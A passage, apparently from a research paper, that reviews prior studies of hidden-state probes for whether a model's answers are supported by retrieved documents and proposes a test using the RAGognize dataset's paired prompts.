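Studies of hidden states have run parts of the test. In CH-Wang and colleagues' altered-source sets, the answers stay fixed, but the published F1 scores don't show how much each answer's score changed or on which tokens. Xiong and colleagues tracked how individual sparse features responded to source edits, but only in selected examples. *CORTEX* runs every answer with and without its documents, but uses the difference as classifier input instead of checking how a trained probe responds.

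The RAGognize dataset of Ridder and colleagues could support a larger test without much new annotation, because its prompts come in pairs, one with the passage needed to answer and one without it. Researchers could take a supported answer to the first prompt and give it to an observer with the second prompt's passages, which are similar but irrelevant. An observer trained before May 2024 could not supply the missing fact from memory. Researchers would first need to relabel the answers, since the second prompt's passages might still support some phrases.
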